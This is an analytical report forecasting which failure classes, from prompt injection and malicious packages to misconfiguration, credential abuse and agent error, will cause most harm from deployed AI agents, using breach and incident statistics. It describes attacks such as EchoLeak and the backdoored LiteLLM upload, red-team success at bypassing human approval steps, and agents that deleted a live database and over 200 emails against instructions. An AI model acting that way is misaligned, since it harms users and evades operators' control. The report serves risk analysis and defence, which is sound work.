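# Forecasting which kinds of failure will cause most of the harm from deployed AI agents

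## What is being forecast, and in what terms

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to use and then acts on what they return. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) define agents this way in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, a study that rebuilds reported agent failures offline to test their causes. A language model on its own produces text, but once it is connected to a command line, a mailbox or a payment account, it can delete files, send mail and move money for the person or company that deploys it. Some of these actions cause harm, and the task is to forecast which kinds of failure will cause most of that harm over the next few years.

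A company can use this forecast to decide how to divide its security budget among filters against hostile text, backups and confirmation steps, and faster software updates, since each works mainly against some failures and hardly at all against others. Insurers face the same uncertainty when they set prices. According to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), they have little claims history to work from, and traditional cyber policies are written for security events such as break-ins. Karthik Ramakrishnan, who runs the AI insurer Armilla, told Reuters, whose report Claims Journal carried, that the harder cases are those with "no conventional attacker and potentially no unauthorized credential use".

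AI rose from 10th place in 2025 to 2nd in 2026 in the insurer Allianz's yearly survey of business risks, while insured losses stayed low, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *AI Risk Is Rising Fast*. The losses may look low partly because of how they are recorded. *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that confirmed AI claims understate the exposure because many losses are recorded under cyber, liability and directors' policies. In May 2026, the US agency CISA and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK issued joint guidance on adopting agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (CISA, 2026), which covers risks of privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability.

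### Incidents and realized harm

Wang and colleagues count an event as an agent incident if something the agent did with a tool caused harm or served an attacker's purpose against a victim. This forecast also counts attacks on the agent or its platform, because they can cause harm without the model deciding anything. For example, an intruder who copies the keys off an unprotected agent server harms its operator.

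Researchers also publish many attacks that have hurt nobody. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 public disclosures, distinguishes realized harm, where a real party suffered a real consequence, from demonstrated capability. It illustrates the difference with two cases from the summer of 2025. A coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database, which is realized harm. A month earlier, researchers had demonstrated EchoLeak, an attack in which a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking on anything in it. EchoLeak worked against a shipped product, but nobody documented harm to a customer, so Kumar and colleagues code it as a demonstrated capability.

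The forecast covers realized harm, and demonstrations are used as evidence of what attackers could do. Counting only realized harm changes the totals a great deal, because 285 of the registry's 487 records are vulnerability disclosures or research demonstrations, and only 5 of those 285 involved realized harm.

### The failure classes

A failure class is a group of incidents with the same kind of cause. The forecast uses seven.

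- Agent error is harm by an agent that nobody attacked. One user of OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, had told an assistant only to suggest deletions; the assistant lost that instruction when it compressed its conversation history, and deleted more than 200 emails.
- Prompt injection means instructions hidden in content the agent reads, which it follows as if they came from its user. The EchoLeak email is an example.
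- A malicious component is a package, skill, plugin or tool server that was hostile from the start or changed after approval. The tool server postmark-mcp went through fifteen clean versions before a new one added a line of code that sent data out, as Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* recounts.
- Misconfiguration means a system set up unsafely. OpenClaw appeared in January 2026, and within the first week more than 1,800 exposed installations were leaking keys and credentials, according to Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*.
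- Credential abuse is getting in with a stolen or leaked password, key or token. In March 2026 an attacker's bot used a stolen publishing token to upload two backdoored versions of LiteLLM, a package on which dozens of agent frameworks depend.
- A known flaw is a software vulnerability that someone has published, usually with a number in the public CVE register and a fix. CVE-2026-25253 in OpenClaw, for instance, lets an attacker run code on a victim's machine after one click. Anyone who breaks into an outdated installation that way is using a known flaw.
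- A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before the software's maker has released a fix. The same OpenClaw break-in would have belonged here if it had happened before the fix came out.

### One cause per incident

Few incidents have a single cause. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) borrow the idea of a chain of causes from accident investigation. The chain runs from the design of the system through the circumstances of its use to the agent's own mistake. If a web page containing injected instructions gets an agent to send private data to a stranger, the causes include both the page and the developer's failure to screen the agent's inputs.

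The LiteLLM attack had a longer chain of causes. The bot took the publishing token through a compromised build pipeline at Aqua Security, then uploaded the backdoored package, which users downloaded nearly 47,000 times in three hours. Counting the attack under every cause involved would make the shares add to more than 100%, so each incident gets one class, based on the cause closest to the harmful step. That cause is a malicious component for a company whose agent framework installed the package, and credential abuse for LiteLLM's maintainers, whose publishing rights the attacker took over.

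Other incident studies use a similar convention. Wang and colleagues classify each failure by the cause closest to the agent's decision, so deleting the wrong database counts as a wrong target even when the task was unclear. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, assigns each incident a single "proximal mechanism". Coders still disagree about borderline cases.

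Because the rule counts each incident under its closest cause, a class's share is a poor guide to how much harm any single defence would prevent. This matters for budgeting, since the closest cause may not be the cheapest to remove. If an agent holding passwords to the live system deletes the wrong database, for example, the incident counts as agent error, and the tally omits the overly broad permissions. Help Net Security, citing a report by the software-security nonprofit OWASP, notes that the permissions that let Replit's agent do damage unprompted are the same ones an attacker would exploit through prompt injection. Taking those passwords away would therefore reduce harm from both agent error and prompt injection.

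The forecast excludes deliberate misuse by an agent's owner, as does the replication study by Wang and colleagues. A criminal who uses an agent to break into companies is committing an ordinary crime with a new tool, and the agent is doing what its owner wants. Such agents matter to the forecast only where they change the cost of attacks. The bot that attacked LiteLLM was itself an autonomous agent, but only the harm to people running agents on LiteLLM counts.

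### Three meanings of "dominate"

A class of failure can dominate by causing the most incidents, the most total loss or the worst single event. These can be three different classes, as in this invented year at a large company:

| Failure class | Incidents | Average loss | Total loss | Worst event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent error | 100 | $2,000 | $200,000 | $30,000 |
| Credential abuse | 10 | $50,000 | $500,000 | $150,000 |
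| Malicious component | 2 | $200,000 | $400,000 | $390,000 |

Agent error accounts for 89% of the incidents but 18% of the loss. Credential abuse costs the most over the year, and the event that might threaten the company came from a malicious component. A help desk planning its staff needs to know the number of incidents. For a security budget, the right measure is usually total loss over the year, which is also the default meaning of "most of the harm" in the forecast. Insurers worry a good deal about the worst event, especially one that hits many customers at once. A Reuters report in Claims Journal cites an executive at the analytics firm Verisk as saying that some insurers are discussing exclusions for cases where one AI model or platform contributes to losses across many organisations at once.

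### The harm decomposition

The expected harm from a failure class is a product of three quantities:

Hₖ = Nₖ × rₖ × Lₖ

Here Nₖ is the number of agents exposed to class k, rₖ is the number of incidents per exposed agent in a year, and Lₖ is the average loss per incident. The share of class k is its harm divided by the harm from all classes together:

Sₖ = Hₖ ÷ (H₁ + H₂ + … + H₇)

Exposure differs between classes. An agent that reads only files its owner wrote has little exposure to prompt injection, whereas almost any agent with permission to delete things can delete the wrong thing. If every agent were exposed to every class, N would be the same for each class and would cancel out of the share. Nobody has a good count of the agents in use, but a forecaster can be badly wrong about the total and still get the shares roughly right, as long as the error is about the same for every class.

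Shares and rates can also move in opposite directions. Suppose 1,000 agents have 10 prompt injections and 10 agent errors in the first year, then 15 injections and 45 errors in the second, and each incident costs $10,000. Prompt injection's share of incidents falls from 50% to 25%, but its rate rises from 10 to 15 per thousand agents, and the loss it causes rises from $100,000 to $150,000. A company that halved its spending on injection because the share had halved would be spending less on a problem that had grown by 50%. If the 15 injections had instead come from 3,000 agents, the rate would have halved to 5 per thousand, even though the count rose.

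Wang and colleagues collected incidents involving AI agents, including research demonstrations. Incidents with an attacker rose from 50 in 2025 to 59 in the first ten months of 2026, but their share of the total fell from 79% to 43% because incidents without an attacker rose from 13 to 77. Without knowing how many agents were running each year, we can't tell whether the rate of attacks per agent rose or fell.

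### Taxonomies without frequencies

The best-known lists of agent failures supply none of the three factors. OWASP (2025) published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, drawing on more than 100 experts and practitioners. Its categories overlap with the seven failure classes without matching them one to one:

| OWASP category | What it covers | Nearest failure class |
|---|---|---|
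| Agent goal hijack | An attacker's text redirects the agent's aims or actions | Prompt injection |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely, within its permissions | Agent error or prompt injection |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Abuse of credentials, delegation or inherited permissions | Credential abuse or misconfiguration |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A hostile or compromised skill, plugin, tool server or package | Malicious component |
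| Unexpected code execution | Code runs where it should not, for example after a sandbox escape | Known flaw or zero-day |
| Memory and context poisoning | Corrupted stored content affects the agent's later decisions | Prompt injection |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | Forged, intercepted or altered messages between agents | Prompt injection or misconfiguration |
| Cascading failures | A fault spreads across agents or workflows | None: it describes spread |
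| Human-agent trust exploitation | A person relies on wrong or deceptive output and takes the harmful step | None: a person acts |
| Rogue agents | The agent behaves harmfully or deceptively, beyond what its operator intended | Agent error |

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) gives an example for most of its categories, such as EchoLeak for goal hijack. An example shows that a failure is possible, and sometimes that it has happened once, but not how often it happens. Counting the incidents in each category would not give frequencies either, because the categories overlap. When Kumar and colleagues applied them to 451 records, they assigned more than one category to 350. OWASP's mapping of prompt injection to six of the ten categories, which Help Net Security cites in support of its headline, is also weak evidence about harm, because a cause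 can be linked to six categories and still produce few incidents.

OWASP has gone further with its sister list, which covers applications built on language models in general. For the August 2026 edition, the project compared the experts' vote with records of 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to sort, its founder told ReversingLabs. Prompt injection still came first. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP's explanation, which may well be right, is that companies fight injection hard, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. But the count would be just as low if injection seldom hurt anyone, and we can't tell which explanation is right without knowing how often attackers try.

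Microsoft's taxonomy comes from its AI red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. The team based the first version, from April 2025, largely on interviews and threat modelling. The second version followed a year of attacks on deployed agents and added seven failure modes: supply chain compromise, goal hijacking, escalation of trust between agents, visual attacks on agents that operate a screen, contamination of a session's context, abuse of plugins and tool protocols, and disclosure of an agent's inner workings. The team reported getting around human approval steps at "very high frequency", and succeeding with prompt injection and with poisoning agents' memory at "high frequency".

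Red-teaming results describe how often skilled professionals succeed when attacking agents is their job. For any class of failure that involves an attacker, the number of incidents per agent is the number of attacks per agent multiplied by the chance that an attack works. Red-teaming is evidence about that chance, but not about how often criminals attack. It also cannot measure agent error, which can happen without an attack.

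### Base rates and reference classes

The forecast needs base rates. A base rate is how often something happens in a defined population, called the reference class. To estimate the chance that a firm's coding agent will delete live data this year, a forecaster might look at all coding agents, at coding agents with access to live systems, or at human engineers with the same access. Each choice gives a different base rate. Narrower classes resemble the case more closely but contain fewer examples, and for agents the closest classes contain almost none.

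Incident catalogues can't be used to calculate failure rates, because they record failures but not how many agents ran without failing. Kumar and colleagues decline to estimate rates from their registry for this reason, and point to older databases with similar limits. Reports to NASA's voluntary aviation system don't show how often problems occur in total, and the maintainers of a public database of data breaches warn that disclosure laws skew which breaches it includes.

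So forecasters have to use data from technologies with a longer record, which is safer for some classes of failure than for others. A stolen key opens an agent's cloud account in the same way as any other cloud account. Forecasters can therefore start with the rates of credential abuse, misconfiguration, known flaws and zero-days in ordinary computing and adjust them for agents. At least one large insurer, QBE, reasons similarly. Its head of cyber called AI "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk" in a statement quoted in the same Reuters report.

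Prompt injection loosely resembles phishing, in which an attacker's message persuades a person to act, and agent error loosely resembles the mistakes of human operators. Both comparisons are limited. An engineer who wipes a database will probably be careful for years afterwards, but thousands of copies of one model can repeat the same mistake in one afternoon. Forecasts for these two classes therefore have to rely more heavily on the short record of agent incidents.

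## What breach reports say about how organisations are harmed

The Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR), which the telecoms company Verizon publishes every year, is one of the largest sources of base rates from ordinary computing. The 19th edition, the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), covers more than 31,000 security incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, of which more than 22,000 were confirmed data breaches.

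Almost a hundred organisations contribute data, including police forces, forensic firms and cyber insurers, and Verizon adds its own investigations and incidents that became public. Every case is coded using a scheme called VERIS, which records who acted, what they did, which asset they affected and how. Actions fall under seven headings: hacking, malware, social (deceiving people), misuse, error, physical and environmental. A case can fall under several headings, so the percentages often add to more than 100. For example, a case in which an attacker tricks an employee into giving up a password, logs in with it and installs ransomware falls under three.

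In this scheme, an incident is any event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. It counts as a breach only if investigators confirm that data reached an unauthorised party. A flood of traffic that knocks a website offline is an incident but usually not a breach. Most of the DBIR's headline percentages are shares of breaches, and in an appendix the risk expert Tony Martin-Vegue warns against reading them as probabilities. Ransomware appeared in 48% of breaches, but a company cannot infer its own chance of an attack from that figure, because it covers only organisations whose breaches were noticed and reported.

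### First steps and closest causes

In the 2026 edition, attackers got in by exploiting a software vulnerability in 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier. They used phishing in 16%, credential abuse in 13% and pretexting in 6%. Pretexting means talking a victim into something in a live exchange, often by phone. Credential abuse was the most common method the year before, at 22%. Part of its fall comes from the addition of pretexting as a new category, without which credential abuse would be at 16%.

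Verizon calculates these shares from the 19,905 breaches that remain after excluding 1,750 that came from error and 766 from insiders misusing their access. Putting those back lowers exploitation to about 27% of all breaches and credential abuse to about 11%, with error at 8%. The ranking stays the same, but the published access figures exclude all harm without an attacker, which matters when applying them to agents.

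Another mismatch is that the access figures record the attacker's first step, while this forecast classifies an incident by the cause closest to the harm. Suppose an intruder exploits an unpatched server, finds an agent's key on it and uses the key to copy a customer database. The DBIR would list exploitation as the way in, while the forecast would count credential abuse. Credential abuse is the first step in 13% of these breaches but occurs at some point in 39%. Its share under the forecast's rule is therefore probably well above 13%, though we can't tell by how much, because a stolen password is also often a middle step.

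Two other headline figures are easy to misread as causes. Third parties played a part in 48% of breaches, up from 30%. This includes attacks that exploited a flaw in a supplier's software, so many of the breaches in the 31% are also in the 48%. A "human element" was present in 62% of breaches, but this covers much more than mistakes. According to DomainTools, its largest component in the 2025 edition was credential abuse, at 32% of breaches, compared with 14% for errors.

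### Who supplied the data

The DBIR also groups breaches with similar features into patterns. The largest pattern, system intrusion, consists of attacks that combine hacking and malware, and 77% of its breaches in 2026 involved ransomware. Miscellaneous errors are unintended leaks, such as a letter sent to the wrong person. The shares below come from the 2026 edition. The error counts for 2024 and 2025 are estimates, calculated by multiplying the share by the total.

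| Pattern | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| System intrusion | 36% | 53% | 61% |
| Social engineering | 22% | 17% | 17% |
| Basic web application attacks | 9% | 18% | 10% |
| Miscellaneous errors | 25% | 12% | 8% |
| Privilege misuse | 8% | 7% | 3% |
| *All breaches* | 10,626 | 12,195 | 22,624 |
| *Error breaches* | about 2,660 | about 1,460 | 1,750 |

Mistakes fell from a quarter of reported breaches to a twelfth in two years, but most of the drop seems to come from changes in who supplied data and how much they supplied.

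Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024) counted an unusually high number of breaches caused by errors. It attributed the jump to new contributors that collect legally required breach notifications, and said this confirmed a suspicion that media coverage and incident-response work make errors look rarer than they are. A year later, the number of error breaches had fallen by almost half. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025) attributed the smaller share of insiders to growth in almost everything else, but that growth can't explain a fall in the number of error breaches. Employees are unlikely to have halved their mistakes in a year, so it is more likely that contributors passed on fewer of them.

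Between the 2025 and 2026 editions, the number of breaches caused by errors rose by about 20%, but their share fell from 12% to 8% because the whole dataset nearly doubled. The 2025 edition included only a sample of the available ransomware data, to keep ransomware from dominating the dataset. The 2026 edition used an expanded bulk collection of data on public extortion and espionage campaigns and on ransomware groups. If the number of system intrusions had stayed at its 2025 level, errors would have made up about 11% of breaches in 2026.

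Even the rise in system intrusion over the last year is doubtful. The 2025 edition puts its share of breaches at 53% on the cover, but inside it lists 7,302 system intrusions among 12,195 breaches, which is 60%. If 60% is right, the share barely grew between 2025 and 2026.

The effect of collection fits into the harm decomposition with one more factor. The number of breaches of class k that reach a dataset is

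Nₖ × rₖ × dₖ

where Nₖ and rₖ are the exposure and yearly rate from before, here for organisations and breaches, and dₖ is the chance that a breach gets recorded. Take a world with 1,000 error breaches and 1,000 intrusions a year. If a dataset captures 20% of each, errors make up half of it. If its compilers then find a way to capture 80% of the intrusions, errors drop to 20% although nothing in the world has changed. Verizon gives a margin of 0.9 percentage points for its breach figures, but that margin covers only random sampling error, and a shift in dₖ can be many times larger.

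Exploitation's lead over credential abuse is better supported. It holds separately in education, finance, healthcare and manufacturing, so it can't be explained by some industries sending in more cases. The size of the lead varies, with exploitation opening 20% of healthcare breaches and 38% of those in manufacturing. The rise in exploitation's share from 20% to 31% is harder to judge, because bulk collection is especially likely to pick up mass campaigns that exploit one flaw against many victims. Credential abuse also grew in absolute terms. Multiplying its shares by the sample sizes gives about 2,200 breaches that began with it in the 2025 edition and about 2,600 in the 2026 edition.

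### Why other sources rank causes differently

*M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) gives figures from investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. In 2025, attackers most often got in through exploits (32%), followed by voice phishing (11%). Email phishing fell from 14% to 6%, whereas phishing in the DBIR stayed at 16%. Mandiant's percentages cover only cases in which investigators could identify how the attacker got in, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

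The two sources agree almost exactly on exploitation, which is somewhat reassuring. But exploits have topped Mandiant's list for six years running and reached the top of the DBIR's only in 2026. If both sources describe the same underlying pattern of attacks, at least one ranking must depend on which cases it includes. Mandiant's cases come from organisations that call in outside investigators, and espionage groups made up 16% of the attacker groups it observed in 2025. The DBIR combines forensic cases with insurers' records, police data and legal notifications, so it includes more routine crime and more mistakes.

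The first steps in Mandiant's cloud cases are different again. According to SecurityWeek, 23% began with voice phishing, 17% with compromise of a third party, 16% with stolen credentials, 15% with email phishing, 14% with insiders and only 6% with exploits. Stolen credentials were thus nearly three times as common as exploits, whereas in the DBIR exploits are more than twice as common as stolen credentials.

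For agents, this difference matters more than any year's trend. Someone who runs an agent framework on their own internet-facing server is exposed to attackers who exploit published flaws. A company that rents an agent inside a cloud service leaves much of the patching to the provider, and its weak points are more likely to be accounts, tokens and connected suppliers. Neither set of percentages is right for agents in general, so a forecaster has to weight them by an estimate of how many agents run in each setting, and nobody has a good count of either.

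A third source, the VERIS Community Database (VCDB), makes its data on each incident public. Verizon explains on the database's page that agreements with partners limit what raw DBIR data it can share, and the VCDB is meant to fill that gap. It began with more than 1,200 incidents, which Verizon took from US health department records, state attorneys general, media reports and press releases. *Data Breach Databases*, which compares such collections, calls the VCDB the most structured and complete its authors had seen.

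Because of those origins, the VCDB probably over-represents some causes of breach. Breach notification laws mostly concern personal data, and hospitals have stricter duties than most firms, so a misdirected medical file is more likely to be recorded than a quiet theft of trade secrets. The same effect appeared in the 2024 DBIR, when notification bodies joined and errors jumped. The VCDB also contributes to the DBIR, so agreement between them would be weak confirmation. But anyone can re-sort the VCDB's cases under other headings, including the seven failure classes, which is impossible with the DBIR's published totals.

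Some reports seem to disagree because they count causes differently. Palo Alto Networks' *Incident Response Report* (2026) found that misconfigurations or gaps in security coverage "materially enabled" more than 90% of the intrusions its staff investigated. This figure counts conditions that helped an attacker, and almost any intrusion has one. If the report assigned each incident a single cause, it would classify most of these cases as credential abuse or software flaws, and only a small fraction as misconfiguration.

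### From breach categories to agent failures

The five relevant VERIS actions correspond to the agent classes as follows. The shares are percentages of breaches in the 2026 edition. For error and misuse, the figures are pattern shares rather than action shares.

| VERIS action | Share | Nearest agent class | How well the match holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 64% | Credential abuse, known flaw, zero-day | Well |
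| Malware | 63% | Malicious component | Badly: the figure is mostly ransomware |
| Social | 21% | Prompt injection | Only as an analogy |
| Error | 8% | Misconfiguration, agent error | For leaks only |
| Misuse | 3% | Agent error | Doubtful, because it presumes a person |

Hacking carries over best to agents, because the attacker does the same thing whether or not the target is running one. Verizon advises companies to watch service and machine accounts in particular, since attackers will probably use those as agents spread. VERIS uses a single code, "exploit vuln", for both published flaws and zero-days, so estimating the split between those two agent classes requires other data.

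The malware figure is nearly useless for estimating harm from malicious components, because ransomware dominates it and attackers usually install ransomware after they have gained access. A hostile package such as postmark-mcp fits the VERIS definition of malware, which covers malicious software, scripts and code that run without the owner's informed consent, but a hostile skill written in plain English may contain no code. The 48% figure for third parties is not a substitute, because ordinary flaws in suppliers' software make up a large part of it.

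Prompt injection resembles a social attack, but VERIS counts only the deception of people as social. Its definition of the "person" asset includes the joking note "No AI chatbots allowed." Someone coding an injection attack would probably have to classify it as hacking, because the hidden text gets around a security control. If injection became common, the hacking total would grow while the social total stayed flat, and a reader of the DBIR might see no sign of a new kind of attack. A forecaster also can't apply the 21% figure to agents, because it reflects how often criminals try to deceive employees and how often they succeed, and both rates could be very different for agents.

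The DBIR's Error category covers two agent classes, misconfiguration and agent error. Its three most common forms are misconfiguration, misdelivery and loss. Misconfiguration, which in the DBIR means putting a data store online without proper access controls, corresponds directly to the agent class of the same name. Misdelivery is the most obvious counterpart to agent error, since an agent can email a spreadsheet to the wrong customer just as a clerk can. Loss has no real equivalent because it mostly concerns things like mislaid laptops.

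An incident is harder to classify when an agent deletes something it was told to leave alone. VERIS defines error as anything "done (or left undone) incorrectly or inadvertently", and misuse as the use of entrusted resources or privileges contrary to what was intended. An agent that wipes a database with its own valid password fits both definitions. Misuse doesn't require malice. In the 2026 edition, 60% of misuse breaches had convenience as a motive, as when an employee emails work files to a private account to finish the work at home.

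A workable rule is to check whether the instruction was still in the agent's context. The OpenClaw assistant that deleted more than 200 emails had lost the order to suggest deletions only, so that was an error. An agent that still had the order and deleted the files because that was the quickest way to finish would look more like the employee with the private account. But VERIS has no code for an AI actor, so a coder would have to assign the act to the employee who set the agent up or to the supplier who built it. Logs often won't show why the model acted as it did, but this doesn't affect the forecast, which counts both cases as agent error.

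### Deleted data is not a breach

The distinction between incidents and breaches weakens the comparison much more. An agent that destroys a database or pays the wrong supplier discloses nothing, so neither failure counts as a breach. VERIS can record the deletion as an incident, because it treats destruction and deletion as losses of availability, but percentages of breaches would exclude it.

Using the incident totals instead doesn't help. In the 2026 edition, 1,750 of the 1,757 incidents in the error pattern were breaches, so only seven recorded mistakes that year harmed an organisation without leaking data. The true number must be far higher, because people often delete the wrong folder or push faulty updates. Few of these mistakes are recorded because most records of error come from bodies set up to receive reports of personal data leaks. Personal data featured in 98% of the error breaches.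 In the notation above, dₖ for accidental deletion is close to zero.

The DBIR also leaves out harm to individuals that can't be tied to a loss at an organisation, so it would exclude a private user's deleted emails for two reasons. The 2026 edition covers a year that ended before OpenClaw appeared.

The best-known example of the gap is the faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike that disrupted banks and grounded planes around the world in July 2024. Verizon coded it as a programming error by a partner that interrupted service, and acknowledged that its incident numbers under-represent the event because there is little public data on the customers affected. No agent was involved, but an agent that breaks a live system would also cause a large loss and leave few records. Insurers see more of these cases, because business interruption leads to claims. Their evidence was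 still anecdotal when the DBIR described it in 2025, but it suggested that interruptions can cost more than leaks over the long run.

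## How often attackers use misconfigurations, known flaws and zero-days

Verizon's 31% figure for software exploits does not separate known flaws from zero-days. Anyone who runs an agent needs that distinction because installing updates promptly stops attacks on published flaws but not on zero-days. Updates also do not protect a server that has no password.

Misconfigured systems are the easiest to attack. An attacker only has to find one, usually by scanning the internet, and can then use it much as its owner would. No register lists these cases, because CVE numbers cover only faults in a product itself, and a missing password is a fault in one customer's setup. Counts of misconfiguration therefore come either from scans, which also find exposed systems that nobody has abused, or from investigators, who mostly see the abused ones.

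To use a known flaw, an attacker needs a target that hasn't been updated and a working exploit, which someone else may already have published. Attackers can also work out what the flaw was by comparing the program before and after the fix. Catalogues of exploited CVEs give a fairly good count of these flaws.

To use a zero-day, an attacker must find or buy the flaw, then write an exploit without a public description of it. Nobody can count a zero-day until someone catches it in use, so every total is a minimum.

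### How many zero-days attackers use

In *Look What You Made Us Patch* (2026), Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues at Google counted 90 zero-days for 2025, compared with 78 for 2024 and 100 for 2023. They combined their team's own research with outside reports they considered reliable. The yearly total has stayed between 60 and 100 for about five years.

This is a count of flaws, so an attack that uses several adds more than one to the total. A few of the phone attacks in 2025 chained together three or more. Other attacks are probably missing from the count. The team found 14 zero-days in edge devices, such as routers and security appliances, and considers that number too low because most of these devices can't run the monitoring software that would reveal an intruder.

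Much zero-day exploitation has little to do with agents. For the first time, Google attributed more zero-days to commercial spyware vendors than to traditional state espionage groups, and a spyware vendor's phone exploit poses little threat to a company's invoicing agent. Groups seeking money used nine zero-days, but a single flaw can affect many organisations. In one of those campaigns, criminals using the CL0P extortion brand broke into Oracle's business software weeks before a patch existed, then sent extortion emails to executives at numerous organisations.

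The number of zero-days is also a poor guide to how many attacks use them. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş searched records from 11 million computers for files that exploited flaws before anyone had disclosed them. They found 18 such flaws, 11 of which nobody had previously recognised as zero-days, and the attacks had lasted 312 days on average. Once a flaw became public, attacks on it rose by up to 100,000 times.

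Suppose attackers use a flaw against 5 companies before the fix and 495 afterwards. Google would count it as a zero-day, even though 99% of the victims were attacked when the flaw was already known. The 2012 figures describe personal computers, so they don't apply directly to agent servers. Attacks probably still increase after a flaw is published, because publication reveals it to every attacker at once.

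### How quickly attackers take up published flaws

CISA adds a flaw to its KEV catalogue when the flaw has a CVE number, reliable evidence shows it has been exploited, and users can do something about it. SecurityWeek's *CISA KEV Catalog Expanded 20% in 2025, Topping 1,480 Entries* (2026) reports that the catalogue grew by 187 entries in 2023, 185 in 2024 and 245 in 2025, bringing the total to 1,484. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) reports 324 additions in 2026 up to 27 November, compared with 224 in 2025, apparently up to the same date.

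CISA's KEV catalogue omits many exploited flaws. The security company VulnCheck keeps a broader list, and *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports 884 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in 2025, more than three times as many as CISA added. VulnCheck also runs real vulnerable servers as bait. In the first half of 2026, attackers exploited 61 newly listed flaws on these servers, and CISA had listed only 12 of them. A rise in the KEV catalogue could therefore come from more exploitation or from CISA recording more of it.

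Measurements of how quickly attackers exploit flaws seem to contradict each other. Help Net Security reports that Google's average time to exploit was 63 days in 2018 and has since turned negative. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) gives a median of 80 days from CVE publication to known exploitation, down from 120 in 2025. An average can be negative because zero-days count as negative values, and a few that attackers used for months can outweigh many ordinary cases. The median is less sensitive to extremes, and VulnCheck's data include old flaws that attackers first exploited years after publication.

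Despite the shorter median, a new flaw has become less likely to be exploited in its first month. Roughly 200 flaws published in the first half of 2026 came under attack within 31 days, compared with 194 in the 2025 group and 196 in the 2024 group, while CVE publications grew by 45% in half a year. Rapid7 (2026) looked at serious flaws alone and found that the number of newly disclosed ones with confirmed exploitation rose from 71 to 146 in 2025. Attackers may be concentrating on the flaws that give them most, which could happen without the total rising.

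All these times describe only flaws that someone exploited, and most flaws never are exploited. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that Google had seen exploitation of one in 431 (0.23%) of the flaws disclosed in the first eight months of 2026. The claim that attackers now strike within days is therefore true of a small group of flaws, mostly in software that is reachable from the internet and gives an intruder a lot of control.

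### Why cloud reports disagree about misconfiguration

People often say that misconfiguration causes most cloud breaches, while Verizon and Mandiant both rank exploitation first. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) shows how both can be right. Its figures for break-ins at Google's own cloud customers rank the causes in almost the opposite order from its figures for Mandiant's investigations across major cloud platforms and online business software.

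| Way in | Google Cloud customers, first half of 2025 | Google Cloud customers, second half of 2025 | Mandiant cloud cases, second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | 2.9% | 44.5% | 2% |
| Weak or absent credentials | 47.1% | 27.2% | not listed |
| Stolen credentials | not listed | not listed | 21% |
| Misconfiguration | 29.4% | 21% | 7% |
| Exposed interfaces | 11.8% | 4.9% | not listed |

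Most of Mandiant's remaining cases began with phishing by voice or email, or with a compromised supplier. Some kind of identity problem played a part in 83%.

Much of the gap between the Google and Mandiant columns comes from the different customers they cover. Google Cloud customers run their own applications on rented machines, and criminals scan in bulk for outdated applications. Intruders were installing cryptocurrency miners within about 48 hours of the disclosure of React2Shell, a flaw in a popular web framework. Mandiant's clients call in investigators when something valuable is at risk, and intruders went after data in 73% of its cloud cases. A miner that runs up a computing bill usually costs less than the theft of a customer database, so the Mandiant column is probably the better guide to total loss, even if the Google column better reflects the number of break-ins.

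The ranking depends just as much on definitions. Under the seven failure classes, most of Google's "weak or absent credentials" would count as misconfiguration, because the attacker guesses a weak password or finds none instead of stealing one. Most exposed interfaces would count as misconfiguration too. Adding these two categories to Google's misconfiguration category gives 53% of incidents for the second half of 2025, more than the 44.5% for software flaws. If the three categories are counted separately, software flaws come first. Palo Alto Networks' figure of more than 90% uses an even broader definition.

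The percentages don't establish Google's suggestion that its safer default settings have closed the easier paths and pushed attackers towards software flaws. They are consistent with totals of 34 incidents in the first half of the year and 81 in the second, so the first-half figure of 2.9% for software flaws may be a single incident. If those totals are right, misconfiguration incidents rose from 10 to 17 and credential incidents from 16 to 22, even though their shares fell. Google also warns that the data cover only a subset of the activity it observed. The jump in software exploitation is too large to be chance, but a couple of mass campaigns could have caused most of it.

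### Langflow and other agent platforms

Langflow is an open-source framework for building agents and the workflows around them. It has more than 145,000 stars on GitHub, and attackers have exploited at least four of its flaws since 2025.

The earliest, CVE-2025-3248, was in a function that checks whether code is valid. In Langflow versions before 1.3.0, anyone who could reach the server could send that function a crafted request and make the server run their code, without logging in. CISA added the flaw to its KEV catalogue on 5 May 2025 and gave federal agencies until 26 May to deal with it, according to *CVE-2025-3248*, GCVE's entry in a public vulnerability database. Paganini (2025) reported the listing the next day in *U.S. CISA adds Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog*. Accounts that date Langflow's first appearance in the catalogue to 2026 are mistaken, probably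 because of a separate flaw that attracted more attention in March 2026.

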